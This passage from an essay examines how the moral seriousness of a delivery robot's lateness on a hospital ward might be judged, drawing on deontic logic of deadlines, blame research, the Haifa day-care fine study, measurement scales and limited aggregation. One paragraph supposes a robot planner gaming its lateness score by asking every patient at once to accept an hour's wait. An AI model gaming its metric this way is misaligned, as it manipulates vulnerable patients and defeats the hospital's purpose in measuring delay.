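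Another common objection to weighted sums, that they can miss reasonable compromises, also applies to strict rankings. Suppose option Z makes the dose 3 minutes late and the meal 8 minutes late. With a weight of w on the dose, its weighted lateness is 3w + 8. This is lower than X's only if w is above 8, and lower than Y's only if w is below 4, so no weight can make the robot choose Z. A strict ranking never chooses Z either, because Y is better for the dose and X is better for the meal.

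Two other methods choose Z. If the ward ranks doses first, with a tolerance of three minutes, Y and Z tie on the dose, and Z wins because its meal is less late. If the robot minimizes the largest weighted delay instead of the sum, with weights of 3 and 1, X scores 12, Y 20 and Z 9.

For a ward, I would combine the two approaches. Doses that can't safely wait would go in their own top-priority class, and clinicians would set a tolerance for each medicine. Routine doses, meals and blankets would share a lower class, where timing weights would determine the trade-offs between them. The robot could then delay the vitamin, but not the seizure drug, by a few minutes to deliver someone's lunch.

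## What makes a late performance morally worse

A hospital that ranks a seizure drug above a vitamin has already judged that bringing the drug late is the more serious failure. Judging the moral weight of a late performance, or how serious the failure is, involves three separate questions:

- How bad was the outcome?
- Did the delay wrong anyone?
- How much blame does somebody deserve?

Bad outcomes, broken obligations and blame don't always occur together. If a power cut traps a robot in a lift and a patient has a seizure before the drug arrives, the outcome is bad, but perhaps nobody deserves any blame. If a nurse promises to visit a patient at three o'clock and comes at 3:07, the patient may have dozed off and never notice. Nothing bad has happened, but the nurse owed the patient a visit at three. A technician who skips a battery check deserves some blame even if the robot gets through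 the shift and every dose is on time.

Whether a robot itself can deserve blame is a disputed question. The people who built, scheduled and maintained it certainly can.

### What the deadline marks

A deadline can mark the point where the act loses its worth, where harm begins to grow, where other people are relying on it, or simply the time that somebody promised. Many deadlines mark more than one of these. Here is the same seven-minute delay for four tasks:

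| Task | Still worth doing? | Does harm grow? | Who was relying on the time? | Did anyone promise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent dose | usually | yes, sometimes fast | the patient and the nurse | perhaps not |
| Shift handover | yes | slowly | colleagues waiting to go home | only through the rota |
| Promised visit | yes | rarely | the patient | yes |
| Returned library book | yes | no | nobody, unless someone has reserved it | through the terms of the loan |

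For the dose, the seriousness of seven minutes is mostly a medical matter, and for some emergencies doctors have measured it. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts had gone into a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can correct. They fitted this equation, with each delay in minutes from the collapse:

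survival = 67% − 2.3% × (delay to chest compressions) − 1.1% × (delay to the first shock) − 2.1% × (delay to advanced care).

Seven minutes without any of the three treatments lowers predicted survival from 67% to 28.5%. If bystanders start compressions at once and only the shock is seven minutes late, predicted survival falls by 7.7 percentage points. So the harm from a late defibrillator depends on what other people do in the meantime. The equation describes averages, and patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways. Because it is linear, it also fails for long delays, predicting negative survival after about 12 minutes without treatment.

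Other emergencies have differently shaped curves. With the disconnected ventilator in the robot benchmark, blood oxygen doesn't fall at once, so the first half-minute of delay does much less harm than the second minute. These curves are time-value functions based on medical data. They describe the outcome of a delay but not the reason for it, so a patient who dies after an unavoidable delay is at the same point on the curve as one who dies because nobody charged the robot.

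A late handover mainly wastes other people's time. If a robot brings the keys to the drug cupboard seven minutes late and six colleagues have to wait for it, they lose 42 minutes between them. They would lose less if they had known in advance and done something useful. The loss could be greater if they have to leave after five minutes, because the robot would then arrive to an empty room and the handover would be worthless.

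The library book is the clearest case of a deadline after which little changes. Returning it at 12:07 instead of noon breaks the terms of the loan, but unless another reader is waiting, it's hard to find anyone worse off. Being late for the promised visit also seems to leave no one worse off if the patient was asleep, but many people would take it more seriously than the late book, so the reason can't be the outcome.

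### Wrongs without harm

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with breaking a promise when nobody suffers. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the value of assurance. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, I have to do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. On this view, the nurse wrongs the sleeping patient because the patient wanted to count on three o'clock and the nurse accepted a duty to make that possible.

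David Owens argues in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that people also have an interest in authority, meaning a say over what others are obliged to do. A promise gives the patient the right to decide whether the nurse may come later. By coming at 3:07 without asking, the nurse takes that decision away from her. Owens uses the term "bare wronging" for a wrong that harms no other interest.

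If he is right, the wrong doesn't grow in proportion to the delay. The nurse overrides the patient's authority at 3:01 as well as at 5:00. Someone could object that "three o'clock" usually means about three, so a minute's delay may not break the promise at all, while two hours clearly does. But that would show only that the promise is vague, not that the wrong is proportional to the delay.

Scanlon's account also shows why warning someone and getting their consent are different. If we have led people to expect something and they will lose by relying on it, one of his principles requires us to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough. A promise requires more, because the person wanted the thing done, not just notice that it wouldn't be.

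Suppose the software of a robot on the ward predicts at minute 10 that the dose will be seven minutes late, and alerts the nurse. She can fetch the dose herself, which may prevent all the harm. If the robot could have sent the alert and didn't, the same delay is morally worse. But if nobody else can fetch the dose, the alert doesn't cancel the robot's duty to bring it by minute 30.

A patient can consent to a delay. If she says "there's no hurry" about a blanket, she gives up her claim to have it on time, so a delay no longer wrongs her. But she can't consent on behalf of the patient in the next bed, and her agreement to wait for a drug means little if she is confused or doesn't know what the drug is for. Forgiving a delay afterwards is different from agreeing to it beforehand, because forgiveness presupposes that the delivery was late.

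### Duties that lapse and duties that persist

The formula F[0,30] p doesn't specify whether the robot still has a duty to bring the dose after minute 30. Researchers in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, have examined this question directly.

*Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues) contrasts a conference paper with a traffic fine. The obligation to submit the paper ends at the deadline, because submitting it later has no effect. But a driver who hasn't paid the fine by the end of the month still has to pay it. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) make the same distinction with an invoice and a wedding cake in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*. They complain that earlier deadline logics, including the one in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004), typically leave out what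 happens after the deadline.

Their own version builds a deadline from separate rules. For an invoice that the customer must pay within 30 days:

1. Receiving the invoice starts an obligation to pay, with no end date.
2. Paying ends the obligation from the next day.
3. If the obligation is still in force on day 31, there is a violation.

A customer who receives the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 has no obligation from day 21 on, so rule 3 never applies. For the wedding cake, rule 1 changes so that the obligation ends at the wedding, because the guests have no use for the cake afterwards.

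Applied to the hospital runs, the two kinds of duty give different results:

| Run | If the duty persists | If the duty lapses at minute 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | fulfilled at minute 25 | fulfilled at minute 25 |
| B and C | violation, then fulfilled late at minute 37 | violation, then no duty |
| D | violation, and the duty is never fulfilled | violation, then no duty |

If the duty persists after the deadline, run D is worse than runs B and C because the robot still has to do the task and doesn't do it for the rest of the shift. If the duty lapses at the deadline, the robot is no more at fault in run D than in runs B and C. But the violation rule applies only once, at the deadline, so it doesn't measure how long the delay was, and neither does the yes-or-no verdict.

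Governatori and colleagues sort deadlines by four features: whether the person has to achieve something or maintain it, whether the deadline limits an obligation or a permission, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the duty persists after the deadline. They find that nine of the 16 combinations make sense. A duty to keep a bank balance positive for 30 days, for instance, can't persist after day 30, because the deadline marks the end of the duty.

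They also give an example of a deadline that involves no duty. The last train to Rome leaves at 22:05, and a traveller who misses it fails to get what he wanted but wrongs nobody. Robots have such deadlines too, such as reaching a charger before the battery runs out. Missing one matters morally only if something else depends on it.

They write that whether an obligation persists depends on conventions about the purpose of the deadline. For medicines, somebody therefore has to decide case by case. The duty to bring a seizure drug presumably continues after minute 30. The duty to bring a pre-scan sedative ends when the scan starts, and bringing it later might be dangerous. If so, the hospital would also need a rule forbidding late delivery.

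When a duty lapses, something may still be owed. If the wedding cake doesn't arrive, the couple may not have to pay for it and may claim damages. Similarly, a hospital that misses the time for a sedative no longer owes the patient the sedative, but it may owe her an explanation and a new appointment.

#### Can a late act repair the failure?

Dignum and colleagues tried two definitions of an obligation to do something before a deadline. Under the first, the obligation holds if, in every possible future where the deadline arrives before the agent has done it, a violation occurs at that moment. This obligation persists after the deadline. But the definition makes too many things obligatory. If a robot is certain to pass the pharmacy before noon, it fails to in no possible future, so doing so counts as a duty.

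The second definition ties violations more closely to failures. There can be no violation before the deadline, and there is one afterwards only if the agent didn't act in time. That violation lasts forever, though the obligation itself ends at the deadline. Dignum and colleagues admit that a permanent violation seems to conflict with common practice, in which people can redeem a violation by accepting a sanction.

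Treating a violation as permanent is partly right, since a dose delivered at minute 37 still missed its deadline of minute 30. But most people would also say that the late delivery repairs part of the failure. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) represents repair explicitly in its logic. In its example, someone who drops litter in a plaza has to pick it up, and is fined only for failing to do so within a certain time. A ward could similarly require a robot that misses a deadline to alert a nurse within two minutes and then complete the delivery.

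Mellema and Dignum also attach a time to each violation, so the same agent can be recorded as breaking the same norm repeatedly. They point out that an earlier deadline logic couldn't represent rent because doing the required act ruled out any violation. Under that logic, a tenant who paid in January could never be in violation for February.

Another difficulty is who performs the act. Dignum and colleagues describe a researcher who has to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, until a co-author tires of waiting and writes it. It's unclear whether the researcher fulfilled the obligation. If a nurse gives up on the robot and brings the dose at minute 29, the patient loses nothing and the ward has met its duty to her. But the robot failed to do its job, and the nurse had to spend time doing it.

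### Excuses, repetition and who has to wait

To judge blame we also need to know why the delay happened. In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues describe how people usually reach such a judgement. For a late dose, the steps would be:

1. They notice that something has gone against a norm, in this case that the dose was late.
2. They ask whether an agent caused it.
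3. If so, they ask whether the agent did it intentionally.
4. If it was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons. If it wasn't, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it and could have.

If the robot stopped to help a patient who had fallen in the corridor, the delay was intentional, so the judgement depends on the reason, which is a good one. If its battery ran out, nobody intended the delay, and the judgement depends on whether someone had the job of charging it and the chance to do so.

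A delay that a robot can't avoid can also have an earlier cause that someone could have avoided. A robot that can make nine deliveries an hour will be late if a scheduler gives it twelve. The person who approved the schedule could have prevented this, even though the robot couldn't, so looking only at the final journey would wrongly excuse the hospital.

Governatori and colleagues chose a logic that can distinguish exceptions from violations. In such a logic, a rule that the robot must help anyone who has fallen could override the rule about the dose. The robot would then have no obligation to deliver on time, so being late would not be a violation. Alternatively, we could describe the robot as still owing the patient her dose but having a sufficient reason to be late. The robot is blameless under both descriptions, but only the second explains why the patient should get an apology. She needed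 the drug just as much, and she had no part in the decision to make her wait.

Disputes about lateness are often about the reason for it. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, quote the mayor of Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, on parents who collected their children late from the town's leisure centres. He accepted that anyone can have an occasional incident, but he complained about a parent who came at 19:30, an hour after closing, and didn't apologise, although somebody had seen the parent shopping at a supermarket earlier. If a railway accident had caused the delay, the staff would have waited just as long, but he would presumably have excused it.

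Repetition raises blame even when each delay does the same harm. The first time a jammed fire door makes a robot seven minutes late, the hospital may not have known about the door. By the tenth time, the hospital has had nine chances to fix the door. Repeated delays can also do more harm together if they always fall on the same person.

The total delay doesn't determine whether the delay was fair. A dispatcher could keep average tardiness low by always serving the most distant ward last. Patients there would wait longer every day so that everyone else could wait less, and they may be the least able to complain. Sharing the same total delay among all the wards would be easier to justify, unless some patients could wait more safely than others.

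People may also judge robots and humans by different standards. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, about an agent that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for not making the sacrifice. Lateness is also usually a failure to act, so the public might be less forgiving of a late robot than of a late nurse. The experiments are only weak evidence for this, because they involved choosing between deaths rather than overdue tasks.

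### When a fine became a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, suggests that charging for lateness can change how people treat the obligation to be on time. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child, but the contract set no penalty.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then, in six randomly chosen centres, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. After twelve weeks they removed the fine without explanation and counted late pick-ups for another four weeks. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each centre.

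| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | With the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where there was a fine, and it stayed high when the fine ended. One explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before, the teacher who stayed behind was doing the parents a favour that they shouldn't exploit. Afterwards they could think of it as a service they had bought. (The money went to the owner of the centre, and the teacher got nothing extra.)

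But Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might have excluded their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that ten shekels was the worst they would face. Both explanations are consistent with lateness staying high after the fine ended, so the figures alone don't show that parents felt less obliged to be punctual.

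*Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes Nick Brown's doubts about whether the study took place exactly as described. He notes that the number of children in each centre appears to stay the same for all 20 weeks. He also reports that when the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked to speak to the centres' staff, the researchers agreed but then lost the list of names. A reader replied that the study gives only one number of children for each centre, which may just be the total enrolled.

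The weekly counts are also noisy. One of the centres with the fine had 35 late pick-ups in one week and ten in the next, and four weeks is a short time to establish what was normal before the fine. Commenters on the post also discuss an online survey in which people said a fine would make them late less often, although people may not behave as they expect to.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment and reported it in a short draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They again used ten centres, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels, but this time they recorded each family's delays. At Rubinstein's suggestion, they got the managers' permission for him to phone them. Lateness rose again when the fine was introduced and was even higher after it ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before. This supports the original finding, but it comes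 from the same two researchers, and the fuller analysis they promise isn't in the draft.

In Asnières, by contrast, late pick-ups fell after the town began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in January 2013. The average went from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin credit three features of the scheme. The town consulted parents and staff before introducing it. It justified the fine more by the trouble that delays caused staff than by their cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

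Because all three came at the same time, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Late pick-ups were also much rarer in Asnières than in Haifa before the fine. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that about 0.6% of pick-ups in Asnières were late, while the Haifa figures work out at nearly 5% in the centres that later introduced a fine. A town where almost everyone is already punctual may have a stronger norm for a fine to reinforce.

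If a hospital hired its robots from a contractor and charged a flat fee for each late dose, the fee would share two features with the Haifa fine. Once a dose was late, the contractor would pay no more for another hour's delay, and it could sensibly pay the fee every day if that cost less than an extra robot. The hospital could instead follow Asnières by charging more for longer delays, explaining what patients go through while they wait, and keeping the right to end the contract.

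## Can a lateness score carry moral weight? The argument examined

A hospital that charges its contractor more for longer delays assumes that a longer delay is more serious and that a number can reflect how much more. On similar assumptions, someone could argue that a lateness score measures moral weight:

1. For a given duty in given circumstances, a longer delay is never less serious than a shorter one.
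2. Numbers can represent an ordering of that kind.
3. A lateness score, suitably calibrated, provides those numbers.

So the score captures the moral weight of a late performance.

A "calibrated" score can be converted to seriousness using a table. Seven minutes could count as 7, 49 or anything else, provided somebody fixes the table in advance. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on raw minutes measuring anything moral.

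### Is a longer delay ever less serious?

The premise that a longer delay is never less serious allows delays of different lengths to be equally serious, and they often are. If a robot should bring towels by noon but the nurse doesn't need them until three, bringing them at 12:40 is no worse than at 12:10. A blood sample for a courier who left at noon is as useless at 12:10 as at five. And if David Owens is right about promises, the wrong in breaking one needn't grow with the delay. These cases are compatible with the premise, but they rule out using plain minutes as the measure, because the conversion table has to give equally serious delays the same number.

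Late acts that do harm are a real counterexample to the premise that a longer delay is more serious. Suppose a patient takes a medicine every eight hours, and two doses close together are dangerous. One dose is due at minute 30 and the next at minute 510. Bringing the first dose at minute 500 is worse than bringing it at minute 37, as the premise predicts. But never bringing it, which is the longest possible delay, is less serious than bringing it at minute 500.

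Finite delays can break the rule too. Suppose a routine blood pressure check is due at ten in the evening and the doctor needs the reading by eight the next morning. A robot that comes at two in the morning wakes the patient unnecessarily, while one that comes at seven does not.

A defender can reply that the robot has two duties in these cases. It must bring the medicine on time, and it must not bring doses too close together. A longer delay is never a less serious breach of the first duty. This reply saves the premise, but the score then covers only part of what is wrong with the delivery, and the total wrong can fall as the delay grows.

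The phrase "in given circumstances" is a related problem, because circumstances change while the patient waits. For example, the next dose gets nearer, or the patient falls asleep. The premise is sometimes false if we let these circumstances change, but holding them fixed means comparing delays that could never happen. An engineer could start instead from a doctor's curve of harm against delivery time, but that curve may fall as well as rise, so the length of a delay would no longer determine which delay is worse.

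Some philosophers deny that wrongness has degrees. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, cites the Stoics, some of whom held that all moral mistakes are equal. If those Stoics were right, the premise would be true but useless, because being seven minutes late would be as wrong as being seven hours late, and the calibrated score would reduce to the yes-or-no verdict.

Hurka answers with an analogy to height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but can be over by a little or a lot. Similarly, a robot either misses a deadline or doesn't, but can miss it by a little or a lot. In Hurka's account, though, how wrong an act is depends on whatever makes it wrong, and for a late dose that need not be the number of minutes.

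### Twice as late and twice as bad

If the ordering holds for a single duty, it is easy to represent with numbers. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, gives the usual condition for "better than", that one thing must get at least as high a number as another exactly when it is at least as good. For seriousness, the minutes of delay are already in the right order, so we only have to give the same number to delays that are equally serious.

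Perhaps nobody can tell a dose seven minutes late from one a second later. If "no noticeable difference" counts as a tie, each delay ties with one a second longer, so every delay gets the same number, although an hour is clearly worse than a minute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes more generally that approximate equality, unlike equality between numbers, doesn't carry over from step to step. The simplest solution is to count a second as a tiny difference instead of none.

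The larger problem is that many sets of numbers fit the same order. Scoring lateness by minutes, their squares or their square roots would make fourteen minutes twice, four times or about 1.4 times as serious as seven, and the ordering gives no reason to prefer one of these answers.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales in 1946 by how much we can change the numbers without losing information. Three of his types matter here:

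| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Example | What it would let us claim about delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | hardness of minerals | 14 minutes is more serious than 7 |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | degrees Celsius | going from 7 to 14 minutes adds as much as going from 14 to 21 |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | length | 14 minutes is twice as serious as 7 |

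People easily claim too much when they compare temperatures. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it looks like a doubling only because of the choice of scale.

Duration is on a ratio scale, so 14 minutes is twice 7 minutes in any unit. But the premise about longer delays supports only an ordinal scale of seriousness, so a dose that is twice as late is not necessarily twice as bad. Whether one dose is twice as late as another also depends on the deadline. Doses at minutes 37 and 44 are 7 and 14 minutes late if the deadline is minute 30, but 17 and 24 minutes late if it is minute 20.

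An order is enough for choosing between two certain delays to the same dose. It is not enough when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one route makes the dose four minutes late for sure, while another has an 80% chance of being on time and a 20% chance of being 20 minutes late. The table gives the expected seriousness of each:

| How we count seriousness | Certain delay of 4 minutes | 20% chance of a 20-minute delay |
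|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes squared | 16 | 80 |
| Square root of minutes | 2 | 0.89 |

All three ways of counting put the possible delays in the same order but lead to different routes, so the order alone isn't enough for the robot to choose a route.

Hurka thinks our intuitions provide at least a rough version of a stronger scale for seriousness. He finds it clear that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. He adds that any view that weighs duties against one another already needs such numbers, both to handle uncertainty and to add up several duties on the same side. That is a good reason to want the numbers, but weaker evidence that they exist.

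Rast argues that "better than" has no single type of scale. Some of the things we compare, such as costs, are on ratio scales, while others can be ranked but show no sign of any further structure. This seems right for lateness. If six colleagues are waiting for the keys to the drug cupboard, a 14-minute wait wastes twice as much paid time as a 7-minute one. But nothing similar shows that a patient whom nobody bothered to tell about the delay suffers twice the disrespect when it lasts twice as long.

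The standard way to get a ratio scale is to join things end to end, as we do with lengths. This works for delays, since two seven-minute waits in a row make a 14-minute wait. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* argues that this method isn't plausible for value. Two broken promises to visit at three o'clock don't obviously add up to one promise broken by twice as much.

### Comparing a late dose with a late visit

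The argument concerned one duty at a time, but a robot that has to choose which patient will wait needs to compare different duties. Suppose we can measure the seriousness of a late dose on one ratio scale and of a late meal on another. Being on time is a natural zero for both, but the scales have no common unit. We can multiply all the dose numbers by ten without losing any information about doses, yet the option with the lower total may then change from delaying the dose to delaying the meal. The weights in the discussion of weights and rankings were judgements about how to compare different duties, and nobody could have derived them from the two scales alone.

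Asking people to compare combinations of delays can sometimes supply the missing unit. Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 that if rankings of combinations satisfy certain conditions, they are enough to build scales whose values can be added. A nurse might compare "dose 4 minutes late, meal on time" with "dose on time, meal 20 minutes late", then do the same for many other pairs.

One condition is that the ranking of dose delays must not depend on how late the meal is. Mealtime insulin violates this condition. Punctual insulin is better than insulin given 20 minutes late if lunch is on time, but it is more dangerous if lunch is 20 minutes late, because the patient's blood sugar may drop before the food arrives.

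A deeper objection is that some failures may have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main argument for this, which Joseph Raz illustrates by comparing two careers. Suppose that on a hospital ward, a painkiller arrives ten minutes late and a robot with a screen arrives half an hour late for a patient's promised video call with her daughter, and that neither failure is more serious than the other. A nine-minute delay to the painkiller would be slightly less serious than a ten-minute one. If the original failures were equally serious, the nine-minute delay would therefore be less serious than the late call. But many people would still refuse to rank those two, so the original failures weren't equal either.

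If this is correct, numbers cannot represent the comparison, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger, and here neither is true.

Philosophers have several replies:

- The failures do have an order, but we don't know enough to find it. The right numbers would exist, and any actual score would be a guess at them.
- "More serious than" is vague, like "bald". James Griffin and John Broome think that apparent cases of incommensurability are borderline cases of this kind. (Broome's main argument depends on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples.)
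- The failures are "on a par", which Ruth Chang considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and they aren't exactly equal, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. If we improve the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, she doubts that any one step could make the comparison impossible.

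For an engineer, vagueness and parity both suggest using a range of weights instead of a single weight. Take the earlier choice between a dose 4 minutes late and a meal 20 minutes late, and suppose a minute of dose delay counts for somewhere between 2 and 8 minutes of meal delay. The late dose then counts for 8 to 32 minutes of meal delay and the late meal for 20, so the range doesn't settle the choice. It still doesn't if the meal is only 19 minutes late, just as the small improvement made no difference in the argument about the painkiller.

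If the robot may pick either option in such cases, it needs a rule that limits switching. Suppose it plans to bring the dose 4 minutes late and the meal on time. It then switches to bringing the dose on time and the meal 21 minutes late, and later to bringing the dose 5 minutes late and the meal on time. The range of weights permits both switches, but the last plan is worse than the first. The robot can avoid this by keeping its current plan unless a new one is better under every weight in the range.

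Raz also argues that people can have certain relationships only if they refuse some comparisons. In his view, someone who thinks companionship can be measured against money may still lead a fulfilling life, but without companionship. A hospital that published an exchange rate between visits to dying patients and hot lunches might likewise no longer be able to offer those patients real company. But its robot still has to go to one room first, so somebody has to choose the order even if the two visits can't be measured on the same scale.

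Incommensurability is a much smaller problem within a single duty. A longer wait for a painkiller usually means more pain and more worry, and it breaks the commitment at least as badly. When some parts of the failure get worse and none improve, we can tell that the longer delay is worse without weighing the parts against each other.

### The invariance argument

A more direct objection to the claim that a lateness score provides the right numbers is that these scores use so few inputs. Rodionova and colleagues define time robustness for a formula, a signal and a moment. Mehdipour and colleagues define their average-based score from the same three inputs, and Buyukkocak and Aksaray add only a tolerance that the user picks beforehand. Tardiness depends on only two inputs, the deadline and the completion time.

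Suppose two patients each receive a painkiller at minute 37, when the deadline was minute 30. At minute 10, a nurse told one of them about the delay, and he said he'd be happy to wait. Nobody told the other, who spent the time wondering whether anyone had heard her. If the robots moved in the same way, their signals are identical, and both runs have a tardiness of 7, a forward time robustness of −7 and a relaxation score of 7/31. The second patient has a complaint that the first doesn't, so the delays differ in seriousness even though every score is the same.

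Calibration can't fix this, because any table that converts lateness scores into a measure of seriousness gives the same result for both patients, who both score −7. A hospital could use a separate table for patients who had agreed to wait, but then seriousness would depend on the agreement as well as the lateness score.

Consent is one of several morally relevant factors that a lateness score can leave out. In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) starts from the idea that an act is more wrong the more value it loses compared with the best alternative, and argues that the difficulty of doing better should also count. Two robots may be equally late even though one could have been on time by leaving its charger a minute earlier, while the other could have been on time only if the hospital had bought a second lift.

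The seriousness of a wrong may also depend on what the robot did instead. Hurka compares two ways to grade a wrong act that also fulfils some weaker duty. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. If only the violated duty counts, the first act is more serious, by 10 to 6. If we subtract the strength of the fulfilled duty, the second is more serious, by 5 to 4.

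Hurka favours subtraction for duties to do good. For other duties, such as keeping promises, he prefers a mixture of the two measures but thinks using subtraction throughout is also defensible. Either way, a score for the rule "bring the dose within 30 minutes" contains no information about the other duty.

### Adding notice and consent to the formula

The obvious reply is to record more. A signal can include anything that a hospital logs, so an engineer could add a predicate q, "the patient has agreed to wait up to an hour", and write

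F[0,30] p, or (F[0,30] q and F[0,60] p).

The rule now allows an hour if the patient agrees within the first 30 minutes. The two patients have different signals and different verdicts, so the invariance argument no longer applies to them. This reply is correct but limited. The argument shows that a score can't reflect facts missing from both the signal and the formula, and engineers can add facts to both.

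The numbers become harder to interpret, though. Here are the results for run B, in which the robot is at the bedside from minute 37 to minute 42, if the patient's agreement stays in force once given:

| When the patient agrees | Verdict | Forward time robustness |
|---|---|---|
| minute 12 | true | 5 |
| minute 33 | false | −3 |
| never | false | −7 |

The 5 is how long the robot stayed, and the −3 is how late the agreement was, although the dose was seven minutes late. Only the −7 still measures how late the delivery was.

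More importantly, somebody has to decide how agreement affects the violation. It might cancel the violation, halve it or make no difference because the medicine is urgent. If each minute has a weight of 3, run B's seven minutes would count as 0, 10.5 or 21. The recording is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decision of whoever wrote the rule.

A planner could also exploit the rule. If agreement extends the deadline, the robot can improve its score by asking every patient at minute 1 to accept an hour's wait. Sick people often agree to such requests. The hospital would then need another predicate for whether the robot had a good reason to ask, which is again a moral question.

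Some relevant facts also aren't in any recording of what happened. Whether the robot could have warned the patient, or taken a faster route with little downside, depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently. A program can estimate this from a model of the ward and store the answer as a predicate, but someone still has to choose the model and decide what counts as "little downside".

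Taken to its limit, the reply makes the argument trivially true. A hospital could ask its ethics committee to rate the seriousness of every late delivery, store each rating in the signal and use a formula that returns it. The score would match the committee's view of moral weight exactly, because the formula would only repeat the committee's rating.

Putting moral judgements into formulas still has advantages. A written rule applies in the same way to every patient, and people can read it and object to it. But its scores track seriousness only if whoever wrote the rule judged well, and the hospital has to defend that judgement on medical and moral grounds.

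### Sixty people for a minute, or one person for an hour

Suppose a robot can either make sixty people wait one minute each or make one person wait sixty minutes. The total delay is the same. To keep other differences out of the way, assume that all of them are waiting for the same kind of thing. The ranking depends on how we combine the delays:

| Rule | Sixty people, one minute each | One person, sixty minutes |
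|---|---|---|
| Add the minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Take the longest delay | 1 | 60 |
| Square each delay, then add | 60 | 3,600 |
| Count the late deliveries | 60 | 1 |

Most people would probably rather spread the delay, since a minute is barely noticeable and an hour can ruin an afternoon. The sum doesn't reflect that preference because it is the same either way. The maximum does, but it gives the longest delay too much weight, ranking one sixty-minute delay as worse than fifty-nine delays of fifty-nine minutes each.

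Squaring is an example of a convex penalty, in which each extra minute adds more than the one before. It avoids both results, but enough short delays can still outweigh a long one. A robot minimizing the total penalty would make one person wait an hour rather than delay 3,601 people by a minute each. Cubing the delays raises that number to 216,001.

Using a convex penalty also means deciding what to square. If one patient gets her medicine a minute late on sixty occasions, squaring each delay and adding the results gives 60, while squaring her total delay gives 3,600. The choice depends on whether the ward's staff care about each wait separately or about what one patient has to put up with over time.

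Many philosophers think that no number of trivial harms can outweigh one grave harm, although enough fairly serious ones can. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle that he says explains both judgements. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) describes the general idea as minimising total harm only when the harms are close enough to each other. For delays, a simple version would ignore any delay less than half as long as the longest one at stake. It would ignore the sixty one-minute delays when the alternative is the hour's delay, but it would count three half-hour delays, which total 90 minutes and outweigh the hour.

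This version can give a strange result when more patients arrive. Suppose a robot can serve only one of two wards in time:

| Patients who will wait if the robot goes elsewhere | North ward | South ward | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | two for 40 minutes (80) | five for 20 minutes (100) | South |
| After new requests | also one for 50 minutes (130) | also two for 60 minutes (120) | North |

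The south ward lost its priority because it gained more new patients, with longer waits. Their hour-long delays raised the cut-off to 30 minutes, so the ward's five original patients no longer count. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes this kind of reversal as one horn of a dilemma that Joe Horton presents for such views. On the other horn, combining two losing groups and combining two winning groups can turn the losers into winners. The paper disputes Horton's claim that the dilemma is fatal, but a hospital that wanted a predictable dispatcher would have reason to avoid a cut-off that moves with each new request.

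Transport planners have a practical version of the same dispute. The UK's Department for Transport puts a money value on changes in travel time when it assesses new schemes (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025, *Updating the Value of Travel Time*). A small road improvement can therefore show a large benefit by saving many drivers a few seconds each. Oxera (2018) reports that some commentators consider such totals misleading and think substantial savings for fewer people, such as the users of a much better train service, are worth more. These commentators cite research in which very small savings had little or no value per minute.

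That research may not be reliable for this purpose. In *The value of small time savings for non-business travel*, Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2014) reviewed the policies of eleven governments and the studies behind such values, in which people choose between hypothetical trips. They found that the method has shortcomings for small savings and argued for looking again at what travellers actually do.

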